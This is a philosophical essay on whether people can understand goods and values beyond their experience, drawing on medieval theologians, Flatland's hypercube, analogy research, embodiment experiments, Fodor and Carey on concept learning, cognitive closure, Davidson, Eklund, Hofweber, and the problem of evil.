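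Aquinas's distinction between what a word means and its way of meaning it helps with this last step. We learn the word "good" from creatures, and our grammar is still suited to them. "God is good" sounds as if God were one thing and his goodness another, while "God is goodness" sounds as if God were an abstraction. Aquinas thinks both express something true, but imperfectly. Some words, though, have something creaturely in their meaning. A rock is material by definition, so "God is my rock" can only be a metaphor. In al-Ghazali's example, "sweet" is like "rock" and "pleasant" is more like "good", and the impotent man's mistake is to keep sweetness as part of the meaning.

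He could hardly have known this by himself, because a person who knows only sugar can't tell which of its features are unique to sugar. He has to rely on somebody who knows both pleasures.

A generation after Aquinas, John Duns Scotus objected that related senses are not enough, because an argument needs at least one concept that keeps the same meaning throughout, so that affirming and denying it of the same thing would be a contradiction. Scotus thought that people take the bare notion of wisdom, remove every imperfection and attribute what is left to God. A shared notion is easy to find for friendship, since "wanting another's good for its own sake" can mean the same thing whether the other is a dog or a person. Finding one gets harder as the good gets further from anything the listener has, and if no meaning stays the same, the listener learns little more than a word.

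### Negation

Al-Ghazali thought that every comparison between God and creatures should come with a denial. For example, God is living, but not in the way that creatures are. Someone who compares paradise to a meal should likewise add that it is not like the meals we know.

In the *Guide of the Perplexed*, Maimonides takes denial much further. He argues that "wise" and "powerful" each mean something entirely different when applied to God than when applied to a man. A mustard seed and the sphere of the stars at least both have a size, but God's knowledge is not a larger amount of what we have. We can therefore safely call God powerful only if we mean that God is not powerless.

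Maimonides uses a ship to explain how denials could add up to knowledge. Suppose one man knows only that ships exist. A second learns that a ship is a thing in its own right and not a property of something else, a third that it is not a mineral, and a fourth that it is not a plant growing in the earth. Others learn that it isn't flat like a door, isn't a sphere and isn't solid. The tenth man, Maimonides says, has almost the same notion of a ship as people who know that it is long, hollow and made of wood.

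The ship example works because the men already know the kinds of things a ship might be, so each denial rules some of them out. If a good is not among the things people know, they can keep adding denials forever without getting any nearer to it. "Not a sphere" helps narrow down what a ship is, but it is also true of friendship and the taste of pineapple. Aquinas raised a different objection, that people who call God living mean more than that God isn't lifeless like a stone.

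Denial, or saying what a higher good is not, is better for removing mistakes about it. Maimonides imagines a man who believes that an elephant has one leg and three wings, lives in the depths of the sea and has a transparent body. He says that this man isn't thinking of an elephant at all. A selfish man who believes that friendship is an exchange of favours may be nearly as mistaken. A neighbour can help him a good deal just by telling him that friends don't keep track of favours or leave when the favours stop.

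### Extending a pattern

Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) is set in a two-dimensional world. A sphere from a three-dimensional world tries to teach the narrator, a square, what a cube is. The square has never seen anything solid, so the sphere starts with a single point and builds up to a cube.

A point that moves in a straight line traces out a line segment. A line segment that moves sideways by its own length traces out a square. A square that moves by the same length at right angles to all its sides traces out a cube. A mathematician can then suppose that the cube moves in a fourth direction at right angles to the other three.

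The new shape has one set of corners where the old shape starts and another where it stops, so each step doubles the number of corners. It also has the old shape's edges, a copy of them, and one edge traced by each moving corner. A square has 4 edges and 4 corners, so a cube has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so a four-dimensional cube has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

| Shape | Dimensions | Corners | Edges |
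|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Square | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cube | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 4 | 16 | 32 |

In general, a cube of n dimensions has 2^n corners and n × 2^(n−1) edges. We can also find the number of edges by counting from the corners. At each of the 2^n corners, n edges meet, and multiplying these numbers counts every edge twice, once from each end, so the number of edges is half of n × 2^n, or n × 2^(n−1). By Pythagoras's theorem, the longest diagonal is √n times as long as an edge, so in four dimensions it is exactly twice as long.

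Nobody can picture this shape, but people know more about it than about many things they have seen. If one person miscounts the edges, another can show them the mistake. The selfish man may likewise learn a lot about friendship before he can imagine it, provided his neighbour can give him something as good as the rule for cubes.

Abbott is less hopeful that such a lesson will convince anyone. His square follows the numerical argument but refuses to believe in a third dimension until the sphere loses patience and drags him out of his plane to see it. The square then reasonably asks to see the fourth dimension as well, where the counterpart of a cube would have 16 corners. The sphere replies that there is no such place and that the very idea is inconceivable, making the same mistake as the square despite being more capable.

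Patterns can also mislead. There are infinitely many regular polygons, such as the equilateral triangle and the square. Leaving aside star-shaped figures, there are five regular shapes in three dimensions, six in four dimensions, and three in every higher dimension. Someone who knew only the counts for two and three dimensions might expect fewer than five in four. The rule for corners is safe because it follows from how mathematicians construct the cubes. Someone who had only the numbers 4 and 8 would have to guess the next one, and 12 would be as good a guess as 16.

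### Why relations carry over

The lesson about cubes describes only how corners and edges are connected, not qualities like sweetness. Structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 as an account of how people interpret analogies, helps to explain why the lesson works so well. Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, which is a relation. They don't conclude that the nucleus is hot and yellow, because those are attributes of the sun.

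People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is more massive than the planets and attracts them, which causes them to revolve around it. People carry these relations over to the atom because they are connected. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but people leave that relation behind because it has no part in making the planets revolve.

Relations carry over better than qualities because things that are otherwise quite different can stand in the same relation. Comparing qualities works only if the unfamiliar good shares the quality of the familiar one, and a good that is really new to the listener probably won't. Al-Ghazali also points out that things can share attributes without being alike. Black and white are both colours and both visible, yet they are as far apart as two things can be.

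People naturally hear "sex is like sweets" as a comparison of qualities. A speaker could convey more by comparing relations instead. For example, people look forward to sweets, get tired of them if they have too many, and often want them most when they can't have them. The impotent man could use this to understand much of what other people do about sex.

But the listener has to notice the relations. Gentner later studied how children and adults interpret comparisons such as "a cloud is like a sponge". Young children tended to say that both are round and fluffy, while adults said that both hold water and give it back. So the people who most need an analogy, because they know little about the subject, may be the most likely to miss its point. Maimonides' believers may have missed the point of their rivers of wine in a similar way.

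Relations can mislead people too. Once people have matched part of a system to something familiar, they tend to assume the rest matches too. Someone who takes the solar system as a guide to atoms will wrongly expect each electron to follow a definite path. A selfish man who learns about friendship from his dog may expect his friends to obey him. Thinking harder about the analogy won't reveal either mistake, but the selfish man will probably discover his when he gives a friend an order.

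### Whether values follow a rule

The same operation produces each cube from the cube one dimension lower. If values had an operation like that, people could apply it to the goods they know and work out the next higher good.

Some standards do seem to work this way. The man who believes in blood feuds may already think that when two of his sons quarrel, neither should decide who was wrong, because nobody judges fairly in his own case. The same reason applies when his nephews quarrel, and when two families do. Following it that far brings him to something like his cousin's court without borrowing anything from his cousin. He can refuse to extend the reason to families, but he should be able to say what makes them different from sons.

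It is harder to find such a rule for goods. The simplest rule is to imagine more of a good thing, which is how Hume thought people form the idea of God, but more is often worse. Aristotle remarks that a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be a sort of madman. Anyone who tries to imagine a higher courage by subtracting fear will end up imagining that man. To choose a better direction, they would need to know what courage is for. Cubes don't require this choice, because each new direction only has to be at right angles to all the others.

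Plato describes a series of goods in the *Symposium* (210a–212a), where Socrates reports what a wise woman called Diotima taught him about love. The lover begins with one beautiful body. He then realises that other bodies have a similar beauty, and comes to love them all. Next he learns to value beauty of soul above beauty of body, so that he can love someone with a good soul even if they are not physically beautiful. Wanting to improve such a person, he comes to see the beauty of laws and practices, and after that the beauty of knowledge. Finally, he suddenly sees Beauty itself, which never begins or ends and in which all other beautiful things share.

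These steps don't follow a single rule. The lover can get from one body to all bodies by noticing what they have in common. To get from bodies to souls, he has to make a new judgment about which is worth more, and what he knows about bodies gives him no reason to make it. He gets from souls to laws by asking what makes souls better. Someone who had only reached bodies could not work out that knowledge comes later, whereas someone who sees 2, 4, 8 can work out that 16 comes next.

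Plato seems to have been aware of this. Diotima says the lover needs a guide, and she isn't sure Socrates could follow her to the top. She describes what the lover would see there largely by saying what it isn't. Beauty itself has no face or hands, and it isn't in an animal, the earth or the sky.

The ladder is more convincing as an account of how someone could learn by climbing it than by hearing about it. At each stage, the lover has a guide to point out the next good, and he compares it only with the one he has just come to know. A man on the first rung who hears about the last one learns much less, and will probably picture the good found there as an exceptionally beautiful body.

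Robert Adams (2003), in *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good*, defends a view in Plato's tradition that would give these comparisons a real basis. He says that great books, beautiful music, heroic deeds and the complexity of a living body are all excellent, but in such different ways that he doubts any natural property unites them. He thinks each is excellent because it resembles God in its own way, so finite goods are images of an infinite one. If he is right, a person who loves any of them already knows something that resembles the highest good.

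Al-Ghazali denied that anything is like God, but his disagreement with Adams is smaller than it sounds. He called two things alike only if they belonged to the same kind, as two horses do. A horse may be as skilful as a man, he said, without being like a man in that sense. Adams doesn't claim that a symphony and God are the same kind of thing.

A person who wants to reason from symphonies to the highest good, however, has to know which resemblances matter, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Adams says that the resemblances that matter are those that could give God a reason to love the thing. To apply that test, a person would already have to know a good deal about what God loves. Similarly, you can learn what a woman looks like from her portrait if you know how portraits work, but if you don't, you might conclude that she is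 flat.

Adams accepts that no human mind can fully comprehend the highest good, even through comparison, so it may always differ in important ways from what people think it is. He counts this as an advantage of his view because it explains why people can always ask whether something they call good really is good. But he says he is no more willing than most people to give up the belief that torturing children is wicked.

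His reason for believing in an infinite good is less secure. He argues that nothing in nature seems able to satisfy people's aspirations for good, and that the goods they do find are fragmentary and elusive. He admits that his view doesn't rest on religiously neutral grounds so far as it depends on this thought. A critic could also reply that people may want more good than exists.

### Whether thinking about value rests on bodily metaphor

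So far, comparison has been a way to describe goods too unfamiliar to describe directly. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue more broadly that people understand abstract things in general through concrete, bodily ones, a view called conceptual metaphor theory. English speakers talk of feeling down, having high standards and giving a film the thumbs up. Lakoff and Johnson treat such phrases as evidence of how people think, and they trace them to bodily experience, since people tend to stand upright when happy and droop when sad. If the theory is right, we understand even familiar goods through comparison, and we could understand a higher good only through experiences of things like height, warmth and light.

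Huang and Tse (2015), in *Re-Examining the Automaticity and Directionality of the Activation*, distinguish two possible meanings of the theory. People may *associate* good with up, as they associate salt with pepper, or they may *represent* good in terms of up, so that they could not think of one without the other. Only the second would limit which goods a mind can understand.

The best-known experiments are in *Why the Sunny Side Is Up* (Meier and Robinson, 2004). In the first study, 34 students saw 100 words, one at a time, at the top or bottom of a screen. They decided as fast as they could whether each word was positive, such as "hero", or negative, such as "liar". They judged positive words faster at the top and negative words faster at the bottom, and the effect was large. In a second study, students judged a word in the middle of the screen and then identified a letter above or below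 it. They identified the upper letters faster after a positive word and the lower letters faster after a negative one. In a third study, students first said whether a mark was up or down and then judged a word. They judged words a little faster after a high mark than after a low one, but a high mark gave positive words no particular advantage over negative ones.

The second and third studies are hard to reconcile with Lakoff and Johnson's view. If people understand good through up, thinking about "up" should make good things in particular easier to recognise. But as Huang and Tse point out, these two studies found a link only in the opposite direction, from value to position.

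Other researchers have had trouble repeating even the first result. McMullan (2016), in *The Embodiment of “Good” and “Bad” via Vertical Space*, obtained the original instructions from Meier and reran the first study with 57 students, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The students judged positive words faster at the top of the screen (771 milliseconds on average) than at the bottom (786), as the theory predicts. But they also judged negative words faster at the top (817 milliseconds against 842), and the predicted pattern was far from statistically significant (p = 0.41). McMullan used a keyboard instead of the original response box. Keyboards measure time less precisely, which might have hidden a small effect.

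Huang and Tse found part of the effect in 51 students in Hong Kong. The students judged positive words faster at the top, but not when they also had to keep six digits in mind. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people represent good in terms of up, because the students were still judging whether words were positive. Huang and Tse then ran five experiments with the letter task and found no overall effect in the combined data.

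The association between colour and goodness has held up better in experiments than the one between height and goodness. *Black and White as Valence Cues* reports an experiment in which 980 people judged positive words faster in white and negative words faster in black, as Meier and his colleagues had found earlier. But McMullan describes six experiments by Lakens and colleagues (2011) in which participants consistently linked black with negative words, and linked white with positive words only when black was there for contrast. Lakens and colleagues suggest that people match one pair of opposites with another. That fits Gentner's theory well, because people carry over the relation between black and white and don't link white with goodness on its own.

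The body does seem to have some influence. Right-handed people tend to associate good things with the right, and left-handed people with the left. *Does Body-Specificity Stand on Solid Ground?* (Dapica, Santiago and Solana, 2025), a review of this research, cites a meta-analysis that found a medium-sized link between value and side (r = 0.31). The review estimates that 71 to 76% of the findings would replicate, though fewer of those based on reaction times. Yet left-handed and right-handed people can agree that kindness is better than wealth. If side were part of their idea of good, we would expect them to misunderstand each other when they discuss ethics, and there is no sign that they do.

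The sympathetic review *Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* describes further effects of height. In one study, people who moved objects upward recalled happier memories than people who moved them downward. Jin, von Hecker and colleagues (2024) report a more modest effect in *The “good is up” metaphoric effects on recognition*. The link between good and up biased people's guesses about where a word had appeared but did not affect their memory for the word itself. An association between good and up would explain all of these results, even if people do not think of good *as* up.

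Everyday language doesn't consistently link height with goodness. Pacini and Barnard, in *When the sunny side is down*, point out that a woman who blows her top has moved something up, and a man who drops his grudge has moved something down, though he is the one who has done well. People also call a particularly good friendship deep.

Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right about where ideas of value come from, those ideas may apply far beyond the experiences that produced them. Children often learn to count on their fingers, then go on to use numbers too large to count that way. The idea of a fair court may owe something to balancing a weight in each hand, which would explain why statues of Justice hold scales. But a judge can decide a case about a broken promise without physically weighing anything, and someone who had never seen a scale could still follow her reasons.

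## Whether some concepts are closed to a mind

A selfish man can follow his neighbour's comparisons only if he already has the concepts she uses or can acquire them. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that nobody can learn concepts more powerful than the ones they already have. Unlike the copy principle, which limits a mind to ideas copied from experience, Fodor's limit would hold no matter how much experience the man had.

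### Fodor's circle

Fodor began with the way psychologists study learning. Suppose a woman looks at cards with coloured shapes and has to work out which ones are "flurgs", a word the experimenter made up. She guesses that a flurg is anything green or square, checks the guess against more cards, and keeps it if it fits. Fodor thought the only serious account anyone had of concept learning was that the learner forms a hypothesis and tests it, as this woman does.

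But the woman couldn't have made her guess unless she could already think of a card as green or square, and Fodor held that being able to think of something in that way is enough to have the concept. So she had the concept before she saw a single card, and all she learned was that "flurg" is a word for it. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls this argument Fodor's Circle. It runs roughly as follows:

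1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a person must think of a hypothesis that contains the concept.
2. Anyone who can think of that hypothesis already has the concept.
3. Nobody can learn a concept they already have.
4. So nobody learns a concept by testing hypotheses.

This hardly matters for flurgs, since anyone who has "green", "square" and "or" can combine them. It matters more for concepts that a person can't build out of others. A shepherd who has the concepts "and" and "not" but lacks "all" can think that this sheep is white and that sheep is white, but he can't think that all sheep are white, however many there are. To learn what "all" means, he would have to guess something like "it means every one of them", and that guess already contains the concept he lacks. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) recall that Fodor presented arguments of this kind at a debate between Noam Chomsky and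 Jean Piaget, who believed that children's thinking becomes more powerful in stages.

Part of the argument is hard to deny. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post defending Fodor, points out that nobody can generalise from examples without a range of possible generalisations to choose from, and that a learner can't have learned that whole range from examples.

But the argument doesn't imply that the selfish man will never have the concept of friendship. Fodor accepted that people acquire concepts, and denied only that they *learn* the basic ones. He thought that people are born with these and that experience brings them into use, much as the sight of its mother prompts a duckling to follow her. If he is right, the man can't learn a more powerful set of concepts than the one he was born with, but that set may already be very powerful.

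### The child who learns to count

Few people find it plausible that everyone is born with the makings of every concept that anyone will ever have. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2011) observes that a chemist might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, and that "element" and "atomic number" are clearly not innate. She wants to explain how new basic concepts arise. Carey (2004) calls the most difficult kind of learning "bootstrapping". She uses the word because pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps is impossible, and many people have argued that this kind of learning is too.

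Her main example is how children learn to count. Many two-year-olds can recite the number words up to ten, but when asked for five toys, they grab a handful. At this stage the words are only placeholders, and a child knows that "six" comes after "five" just as she knows that "meeny" comes after "eeny".

Over the next year or so, she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". She can do this because she can keep track of three or four objects at once without counting them. She can also tell a large pile from a small one, but neither ability lets her think of exactly seven toys.

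Then she notices that each time she moves one word along the list, the set gets one object bigger. She extends this to all the words she can recite, so "seven" now means one more than six. She still can't tell seven toys from eight at a glance, but she can now think about exactly seven. Carey concludes that the girl has a more powerful set of concepts than she started with.

### Whether the child already had the concept

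Critics have raised two main objections to this account. One is that the first three number words don't settle how the list goes on. A child might conclude that the numbers start again at some point, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. The philosopher Jacob Beck replies that this is a problem for everyone who thinks people learn from examples, because any set of examples fits many rules.

The other objection is that Carey's account is circular. Georges Rey argues in *Innate and Learned* (2014) that a learner must understand an analogy to use it. To see that each number word means one more than the last, the girl must already be able to think of "one more" than any number, but that is most of what she is supposed to be learning. In Rey's view, experiments with children can show when a concept first appears in their behaviour, but probably not whether their minds could already express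 it.

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes a program that learns number words by statistical inference. It makes the same leap that children do, from a few words to the whole system, so the leap isn't mysterious. But the program could use rules that refer to themselves from the start, and such a rule makes it possible to go on counting forever. Rey could fairly say that the program could express the numbers all along and only had to find the right combination of what it already had.

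Carey's defenders have at least two answers. Deigan's is that people can do something by luck without having the ability to do it, as when a beginner at darts hits the bullseye once. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate hypotheses partly at random. If so, a learner might happen to have a thought that contains a new concept, find that it fits the evidence, and only then become able to think it whenever she likes. Fodor's second step would then be false, because the learner could have the thought once without yet having the concept.

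Beck answers instead that the girl needn't form the hypothesis at all. She may get into the habit of saying the next word whenever she adds a toy, and she can form this habit without already having the concept it produces. The order of the words and the way her memory works keep the habit regular, and once she relies on it in her reasoning, "seven" does everything that a concept of seven should do.

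Rey might reply that the girl must at least have had a mind capable of acquiring such a habit. That is true, but nobody disputes it. Fodor's argument seemed to show something much stronger, that a mind's present concepts fix what it can learn, and the answers from Deigan and Beck give good reason to doubt that.

Children may not learn numbers in Carey's way. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, doubts that they do, and suggests that language may help children combine concepts they already have. But the selfish man only needs such learning to be possible. He might learn the word "friend" as the girl learns "six", by first picking up how people use it. For example, friends visit each other in hospital and don't keep track of favours. If he follows these rules, he may later find that he can think about people in a way he couldn't have pieced together beforehand.

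Carey (2014) distinguishes concepts that people learn easily from those that take years of study, which many people never acquire despite long teaching at school. When someone fails to learn such a concept, it can be hard to tell whether a better teacher, more time, or more interest in the subject would have been enough.

### Cognitive closure

Some minds may be unable to acquire certain concepts, however much time and help they get. The philosopher Colin McGinn named this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of that property. A dog's mind is presumably closed to the property of being a prime number, which reflects a limit of the dog's mind rather than anything strange about prime numbers.

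McGinn thinks that human minds are closed to whatever feature of the brain explains consciousness. People find conscious experiences when they look inward, but nothing that links those experiences to the brain, and when they study the brain they find only more facts about the brain. According to de León, McGinn also reasons that people can form concepts only of the kinds of consciousness they have themselves, so a blind man can't fully grasp the concept of a visual experience.

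*Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* (2017) argues that people might be able to represent the right answer to a question even if they could never get an intuitive feel for it. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the four-dimensional cube, which they can describe but can't picture. Likewise, a mind might be closed to a higher good, in that it could never imagine it, but still be able to identify it and reason about it.

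McGinn's definition is clear, but it is much harder to show that human minds are closed to anything in particular. Arias Domínguez (2019) writes in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn acknowledges his thesis is an intuition and not strictly an argument. People have not yet explained consciousness, but that is only weak evidence that they never will.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues more generally that something could be beyond our understanding, without trying to say what.

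Nagel asks us to imagine people who permanently have a mental age of nine. (Psychologists no longer think of intellectual disability in this way, but the argument requires only that some people could never understand certain things.) These people can talk, make plans and learn a lot about the world, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. If everybody were like this, nobody would be able to understand the equations, but they would still be true, and magnets would behave exactly as they do now.

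Next, Nagel imagines beings who are as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds. They could correctly say that there are things about the world that we can't conceive. Finally, he imagines that these beings don't exist but the world is otherwise the same. What they would have said about us is still true.

The first half of this argument seems sound. It shows that a truth can be beyond everyone who exists, so "nobody could ever understand it" doesn't imply "it isn't so". The second half shows less, because when Nagel imagines superior beings who understand things we can't, he already assumes that there are such things. The existence of minds below ours doesn't guarantee this. A small child usually loses at noughts and crosses to an adult who knows the game, but no being could beat the adult in the same way, because an adult who makes no mistakes never loses. It would be surprising if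 human understanding were also at the top, since it varies so much from person to person and could easily have been a little worse. Some things are therefore probably beyond us, though this doesn't prove it.

The nine-year-olds might also be unable to understand some standards of value. They might share sweets fairly but never understand why a pension fund owes anything to people who haven't been born yet. The reasons for that standard would be just as good even if nobody could understand them.

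### Davidson's interpreter

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson questions whether we can make sense of minds whose concepts are radically different from ours. If their concepts were that different, he reasons, we would be unable to translate their language, and he asks what reason we would then have to think they had one.

Suppose visitors from another planet make complicated noises at one another. To regard the noises as speech, we have to attribute beliefs and intentions to the visitors, and we can hardly say what they believe without translating what they say. An interpreter wouldn't help. Davidson imagines a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, who tells us he is translating from Plutonian, which we can't. We would have to wonder whether we had translated his Saturnian correctly.

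Davidson considers two other ways we might recognise a language. The first is that it organises the world. But to organise a closet is to arrange the things in it, and we could translate a language that sorted the same things as ours. The second is that it fits the facts. For a set of sentences to fit all the facts is just for them to be true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thinks that we have no idea what truth in a language would be apart from translation. We explain what it is for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and to say this we have to translate it.

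Davidson then considers languages that we can partly translate. If a friend looks at a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a handsome yawl, which is another kind, he may have mistaken one for the other. If he can see it clearly, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently. We can decide between these explanations only because we assume that he is right about most other things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks that nobody can interpret a speaker without it. He concludes that we could never have good grounds for thinking that another speaker's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike ours.

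Nagel regards this as a form of idealism, the view that what there is depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* says he objects to the thesis that, necessarily, if something exists, someone with mental capacities roughly like ours could conceive of it. In reply, Nagel supposes that one of the nine-year-olds takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. We know that there are, but another nine-year-old could use Davidson's argument to argue that the first was talking nonsense. The argument would mislead them, so it may be misleading us too.

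This is a good answer to the thesis, but Davidson may not need a thesis that strong. When he introduces failures of translation, he says in passing that he will neglect "possible asymmetries", and Nagel's example is an asymmetry. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, while they can translate only part of what we say. Similarly, a real child who knows only "one" and "two" can't translate "seven hundred", but the adults around her are obviously speaking a language. *Schemes and Rudiments* similarly argues that Davidson's claim that all languages are translatable doesn't fit how people acquire languages or how languages evolve.

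So Davidson gives us good reason to think that we couldn't *recognise* a mind that had nothing in common with ours. But he doesn't rule out a mind that shares a great deal with ours and also has concepts we will never have. Both points matter equally to someone who hopes to learn about a higher value from another being. If all of that being's preferences were unintelligible to us, we would have no grounds for saying that it valued anything. We could recognise it as having higher values only if it also had many values that we understood, such as avoiding injury or telling the truth.

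### Communities with different basic norms

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund describes a way people could differ about values even though they understood each other completely. Normative concepts are those we use to decide how to act, such as "ought", "right" and "good".

Imagine two communities, one in a valley and one on the coast. Both use the word "ought" to settle what to do, and both blame people who don't do what they ought. But people in the valley say a man ought to avenge an insult to his family, and people on the coast say he ought to go to court. The natural explanation is that they disagree and at least one community is mistaken. Eklund considers whether "ought" instead stands for a different property in each community, as "yawl" did for the two friends.

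We can call the valley's concept "vought". It may be true both that the man vought to take revenge and that he ought to go to court, and both communities can know both facts. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what follows for someone who knows that they ought to do one thing but, under an alternative concept like "vought", are to do something incompatible with it.

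The man might ask which of the two concepts he ought to use, but "ought" already expresses one of them, the coast's. It may well be true both that he ought to use the coast's concept and that he "vought", in the valley's sense, to use the valley's. He seems to want a neutral way to ask which concept is really better, and it is hard to find words for that question that don't already belong to one side.

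Eklund's problem is most serious for people he calls ardent realists. As Drake (2020) explains in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, they are motivated by the thought that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. They could reply that any concept people use to settle what to do must refer to the same property, because it is used that way. The two communities would then be disagreeing, and "vought" would be the valley's word for "ought". But it is far from obvious why a concept's use should determine its reference so precisely.

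Tristram McPherson, reviewing Eklund's book, rightly calls it an "apparent possibility" that we might have lived by different normative concepts, because Eklund doesn't show that any community like the one in the valley exists. Davidson would add that the further the community's "ought" departed from ours, the more reason we would have to suspect that we had mistranslated it.

Even if alternative normative concepts are possible, they aren't closed to us. Anyone can learn "vought" in a minute and use it to predict what people in the valley will praise. The difficulty is in justifying standards and ranking them. When we call one standard higher than another, we use some concept of what makes a standard better, and people who lived by a different concept could rank the standards the other way without making a mistake. Most actual disagreements probably don't involve such different concepts.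 The man who believes in blood feuds already accepts that nobody judges fairly in his own case, so his cousin can appeal to a reason they share.

### Facts that nobody could tell us

Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality*, asks whether there are facts that humans could never state or even think. He sets some easy cases aside. Nobody could list the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth, but only because there isn't enough time. When people say words can't express how happy they are, they mean that words won't make the listener feel it, even though "extremely happy" states the fact well enough.

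He suggests a test for the remaining cases. Suppose an alien knows some fact and speaks our language fluently. If the alien couldn't tell us the fact however hard it tried, the fact is beyond us in principle.

Few facts would pass this test, because the alien could lend us words. If it enjoyed some good that no human had ever encountered, it could call the good "blim" and tell us that blim is better than friendship. We could then think so too, and we might be right. Hofweber remarks that a borrowed word may be enough to represent a property but not to understand it. Someone who borrowed "blim" could identify the good and trust the alien about its rank, with no idea of what it was like or why it was good.

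A fact would be harder to pass on if our thoughts had the wrong structure for it. If people could only form sentences that give a property to a thing, like "the milk is sour" and "the milk is warm", they couldn't say that the milk is sour *because* it is warm. Teaching them the word "because" wouldn't help, since their sentences would have no place for it. Our own thoughts may lack a similar structure, and we wouldn't know what was missing.

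Hofweber finds several reasons to expect that human minds cannot represent everything. They evolved to deal with medium-sized objects, such as things to eat or avoid, and there is no obvious reason why they should be able to represent everything else. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and other creatures might similarly be able to represent things that we cannot. If we could represent everything, it would be a remarkable coincidence that needed an explanation.

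Yet people never seem to run into a fact they can't express. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from arithmetic. If you add, subtract or multiply integers, you always get another integer. A creature that knew only these numbers and these operations would never come across a half, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two of its numbers. It could answer every question it knew how to ask, and would naturally conclude there were no other numbers. Our concepts may form a closed system of this kind. In that case, he thinks, we can trust them on ordinary questions, such as who ate the last apple, but should be modest about claims about reality as a whole.

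The selfish man may have a closed system of values. Whatever anyone proposes to him, he asks what he would get out of it, and the answer is always money, comfort or praise. He never comes across a good that he can't describe in these terms, so he concludes that there aren't any. But a closed system can be easy to open. If someone gives the creature the number ½, it can reach 1½ by adding, ¼ by multiplying, and infinitely many other fractions. The man's fondness for his dog might open his system in the same way, because he cares about the dog even though it brings him no advantage. Some values might still be out of his reach, just as the creature can never reach ⅓ with ½ and the same three operations.

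Hofweber gives reasons to expect that some facts are beyond us, but he doesn't believe that any are. Those reasons all assume that facts are already there and that our sentences pick out some of them. He thinks that talk about facts may work differently. If a girl wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. Here "something" sums up what we could say more specifically, that she wants a unicorn, or a pony, or a bicycle, and so on, and doesn't pick out an object.

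Suppose "every fact" works in the same way. "We can express every fact" would then sum up a very long list: we can express that snow is white, that two is even, and so on for every sentence in our language. Every item on that list is true, so we could express every fact. Even aliens with better technology couldn't know a fact that we were unable to state. Hofweber admits that whether talk about facts works this way is largely an empirical question about language. Based on his other work, he thinks it does, so he sides with the view that no fact is beyond us.

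The nine-year-olds make this hard to accept. If their language works as Hofweber thinks ours does, they can reason in the same way and conclude that they can express every fact. Their claim would be true as they mean it, since it covers only the facts their language can express. But we would still know things about magnets that they could never learn. If the aliens are related to us as we are to the nine-year-olds, they know things we could never learn, even if our own claim is true as *we* mean it.

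Hofweber also leaves aside the view that value judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. If that view is right, a person could state every fact about friendship and still lack the attitude other people express when they call it good.

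## Goods and moral status beyond human understanding

If some goods are beyond human understanding, people have to act without knowing what those goods are. In his 1895 lecture *Is Life Worth Living?*, the American philosopher William James imagines a dog in this position, strapped to a board in a laboratory and shrieking at the scientists who cut into it. As far as the dog can tell, it is in a sort of hell. The experiment will help relieve the suffering of other animals and people, but James thinks no dog could ever understand this. He suggests that human life may also belong to a wider world that we can't see, and that our suffering may have a purpose there.

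The purpose James describes is good, but not for this dog, which suffers so that others can be cured. James assumes that the dog would approve anyway. If it caught a glimpse of the purpose, he says, "all that is heroic in him would religiously acquiesce". But people can understand what medical research is for and still refuse to let anyone cut them open for it, and we don't usually think they have missed something. So even if our suffering serves a good purpose that we can't grasp, we might still object to it if we understood that purpose.

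The dog would have the same evidence if the scientists were cutting it open for fun. We know they aren't because we can ask them, but we can't check the purpose of our own suffering that way. James says people are free to trust, at their own risk, in anything that is possible and has some analogy in its favour, but he doesn't claim to prove that our suffering has a purpose. The dog's case is one such analogy, though a pessimist could use it just as well.

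### From seeing no good to there being none

Philosophers of religion have gone into these questions most thoroughly because of an argument against the existence of God. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire, suffers terrible burns and takes days to die. Nobody knows of any good that would justify letting this happen. If a perfect being is one that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, the argument runs roughly as follows:

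1. We know of no good that would justify a perfect being in letting the fawn suffer.
2. If there were such a good, we would probably know of it.
3. So there is probably no such good.
4. A perfect being would prevent any suffering that no good justifies.
5. So there is probably no perfect being.

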